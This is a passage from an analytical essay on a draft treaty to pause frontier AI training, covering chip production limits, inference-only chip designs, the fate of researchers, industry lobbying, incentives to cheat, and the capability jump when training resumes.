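Inference still matters indirectly, because it gives people a reason to buy chips. If governments banned inference but didn't limit chip production, sales would probably still fall sharply. But some buyers could afford to stockpile chips to use after the pause. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, according to Ramzanali, and they have large businesses besides selling access to AI models. Governments could also stockpile chips.

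By comparison, Anthropic could use its hypothetical profit of $26 billion to buy around 780,000 H100s a year at their release price of $34,000, before spending anything on buildings or power. That is about 4% of the 18 million H100-equivalents added in the example's past year. The share would be higher with newer chips, which provide more computing power per dollar, but one company's inference profits still wouldn't sustain the current growth in chips.

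A production limit would stop even a very profitable industry from enlarging the world's stock of AI chips. A ban on inference without a production limit would let buyers decide how much the stock grows. So the production limit matters more to the size of the restart than whether inference is permitted.

Halting chip production would not stop algorithms from improving. Three more years of progress at the assumed pace would make the existing chips as useful as 27 times as many today, a far larger increase than three years of flat chip sales would bring. Preventing that would depend on the ban on research.

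### How the draft would limit production

Article VI, paragraph 7 of the draft treaty lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limits should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a stockpile that would help a country build superintelligence soon after leaving the treaty.

The Council may set a limit but doesn't have to, and Scher and colleagues don't suggest a number. If negotiating the limit took a year while sales kept growing, the example's 30 million H100-equivalents would become 75 million. The meaning of "modest" also matters, because growth of 10% a year would make the stock a third larger after three years, while 25% would nearly double it.

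Even replacement alone would keep a lot of factories busy. Suppose chips last four years. Because sales have grown so fast, most of the 30 million are new, and they would need replacing in this order:

| Year of the pause | H100-equivalents to replace | Compared with sales in the year before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million | 11% |
| 2 | 2.9 million | 16% |
| 3 | 7.2 million | 40% |
| 4 | 18 million | 100% |

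Chipmakers would have to cut production by nearly 90% in the first year, then return to the old level by the fourth. A steady 7.5 million chips a year would be easier to plan for, and would still be about 40% of their sales in the year before the pause. The Council might set the figure lower, since companies often replace chips because better ones are available, and an old chip may work for much longer than four years.

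A limit also has to be based on computing power, not just the number of chips. For example, replacing every H100 with one of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would increase 8-bit computing power almost ninefold without adding any chips. The drafters use H100-equivalents elsewhere in the treaty, but in the production clause they refer only to the "total annual production of AI chips". One of the precedents they cite for numerical limits, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, limited warships by displacement, which is closer to what a chip treaty would need.

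Unless old chips are removed as new ones arrive, replacement increases the total number of chips. Article V of the draft covers this quite well. The technical body counts a broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, and owners can't sell its parts without permission.

The draft is weaker on factories. The clause is meant to keep excess production capacity from building up, but it limits what factories make and doesn't require any of them to close. A company could run its plants at 40% of capacity during the pause and return to full output afterwards. The draft does control sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a factory can keep producing for many years. Every transfer of equipment between members would need the Council's agreement.

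Scher and colleagues also considered banning all production of new AI chips, but decided against it because new chips could do useful work. A ban would reduce the risk of smuggling, but inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or were making other kinds of chip.

A complete ban would also gradually end inference. If chips lasted four years, 18 million of the 30 million would be left after three years and none after four. The effect would be like switching the chips off slowly, giving hospitals and businesses time to find alternatives. That might suit people who worry about a restart but don't want to take AI away suddenly.

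### Chips that could only run models

Governments could instead let production continue but require new chips to be bad at training. AI services could then grow without increasing the number of chips that matter most for a restart. If chipmakers sold 18 million H100-equivalents of these new chips a year for three years, the world would have 84 million H100-equivalents in total, but only the original 30 million could train models well.

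One way to make such a chip is to give it fast memory and slow arithmetic. The H100 in the first section's example could in principle generate text for about 300 users at once before its arithmetic speed slowed it down. A chip with the same memory and a tenth of the arithmetic speed could serve about 30 users at once, each as quickly as on the H100, but would take roughly ten times as long to train a model.

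The chip would process prompts more slowly, which would significantly affect busy services, agents and anyone working with long documents. A country could also make up for training at a tenth of the speed by using ten times as many chips.

A stricter design would fix the parameters of one approved model permanently in the circuits. The chip could run that model but no other. It would become useless if inspectors removed the model from the approved list, and its owner couldn't correct a dangerous fault in the model without discarding the chip. Companies might not want to buy hardware with these risks, especially if they expected the pause to end soon.

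Chips that can load new parameters would help with a restart even if they were bad at training models. They could generate the attempts in reinforcement learning, leaving the older chips free to calculate updates. Generating attempts occupied about 82% of the chips in Beam's run. Only the design with fixed parameters would prevent this use. The factories could also go back to making ordinary AI chips once the pause ended, so a rule on chip design would delay the growth in training hardware more than prevent it.

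### What would happen to the researchers

A restart needs people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research that the treaty would ban. Companies could use income from inference to pay them to stay. If keeping a researcher cost $1 million a year (an assumed figure), employing all 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies would cost $5 billion a year, about 7% of what Anthropic alone earns in a year at its third-quarter rate.

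But money might not be enough for a rapid restart. Researchers whose main interest is building more capable models would have little work they could legally do, and many might leave for universities or other industries during a long pause. Others could move into safety research. The dot-com crash, in which Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs according to Ramzanali, suggests that companies would also lay people off.

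Losing the researchers would delay a restart, but perhaps not for long. Companies would keep their code and training data unless a treaty made them delete both. Models already write most of the code at Anthropic, so a smaller team could do more than it could have in the past. A team that had spent years away from large training runs would still have to relearn things that nobody had written down, though it's hard to know how much that would slow the team down.

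Dispersal would also make inspectors' work harder. They can interview 5,000 people at a few companies about their work, but if the same people had moved to hundreds of employers in dozens of countries, inspectors would find it harder to notice a group of them joining a secret project. A government might therefore prefer companies to keep their staff if it feared cheating during the pause, but prefer the staff to leave if it worried more about a rapid restart. There is no data on which effect would be larger.

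### Who would lobby to end the pause

Companies could also spend income from existing models on lobbying, but it isn't obvious whether they would lobby for or against a pause. Anthropic's commitments give it a strong reason to want growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan built around self-improving AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A pause that bound every company would remove the danger of losing to rivals in this way, but it would also rule out the plan on which investors had valued Anthropic.

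Shareholders, chipmakers and builders of data centres would have reasons to press for an early restart. Some would have borrowed heavily, expecting growth. Ramzanali points out that pension funds and life insurers have also invested in the industry, so politicians would hear from people with no direct connection to AI companies.

A company with modest financial commitments and a popular model might prefer that the pause continue. It wouldn't have to pay for the next generation of models, and no new competitor could legally train a large one. Chip owners could also gain if a production limit made chips scarce. Such companies could publicly defend the pause on safety grounds while mainly protecting their profits. They would have less reason to support it if prices fell or if they hoped to earn even more after a restart.

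Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but that it wants other measures to slow development to cover the whole industry. This position suggests that at least one large developer might accept common rules, but because it predates any pause, it doesn't show whether the company would still support them after several years of flat revenue.

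The profits could make cheating less attractive. Suppose a company expects to earn $26 billion a year for ten years if it obeys the rules, and would lose all of it if inspectors caught it training in secret. With a chance p of being caught, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than

p × $260 billion ÷ (1 − p)

If the chance is 50%, the gain has to exceed $260 billion. If it is 90%, the gain has to exceed $2.3 trillion, which is more than the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion stock market valuation that Anthropic reportedly hoped for. A company that earned nothing during the pause would have much less to lose.

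The calculation depends heavily on inspectors being likely to catch the company, and it leaves out the threat of prison, which might deter executives more than lost profits. It also fails for anyone who thinks superintelligence would be worth far more than a few trillion dollars. Governments are the more serious concern in a treaty between the United States and China, and a government deciding whether to cheat would probably care more about military power than chatbot revenue.

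### The jump when training resumes

Even if chip production continued throughout the pause, developers would end it with no more computing power than they would have had without one. In the example, they reach 469 million H100-equivalents either way. But after a pause, they could go straight to a training run 16 times as large as their last one, without having studied the several generations of models they would otherwise have trained as they gradually put the new chips to use.

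A rapid restart could be dangerous if problems appear only in larger models. A pause gives researchers more time to prepare, but they would have had no chance to test their methods on the intermediate models that were skipped. Whether the extra time outweighs the lost practice depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

Other technologies may not have this problem as much. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that progress in many fields depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which gets cheaper even if frontier development stops. An unsigned comment is weak evidence, but the argument is sound, though it applies less to a pause that also limits chip production. Computing power can only keep getting cheaper at the recent rate if chipmakers keep designing and selling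 better chips.

Governments could also spread out the jump by raising the limit on training in steps. If they doubled it every six months, it would rise 16-fold in two years, and researchers could examine the models at each step. Inspectors would have to keep enforcing the limit throughout those two years, while every company would be eager to train beyond it.

The draft also allows for an even more controlled ending. Among the conditions that might justify lifting restrictions, Scher and colleagues list broad agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a single AI project that proceeds cautiously under global monitoring. In that case, companies wouldn't race each other with all they had saved. But a treaty can also end because a country withdraws, and then nobody could enforce a gradual return.

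Some critics of a long pause think governments might never restart training if they foresee a jump in AI capabilities when it resumes. As unused computing power and better algorithms accumulate, resuming looks riskier, so governments extend the pause. The longer pause makes the potential jump larger, so governments become more reluctant to resume. They could keep extending it for decades, even if each government originally wanted a short pause.

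Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others became permanent. Scientists lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, once they had rules for doing it safely. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Neither case involved a growing stock of hardware, so they don't show that fear of sudden progress would make a pause on AI training permanent.

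People disagree about whether this would be bad. The critics worry about the medical advances and wealth the world would give up, and about the surveillance needed to enforce a ban as training got cheaper. The drafters think a pause lasting decades may be what safety requires. A production limit should appeal to both groups, because it reduces the hardware jump and so removes one reason to delay a restart that governments otherwise consider safe.
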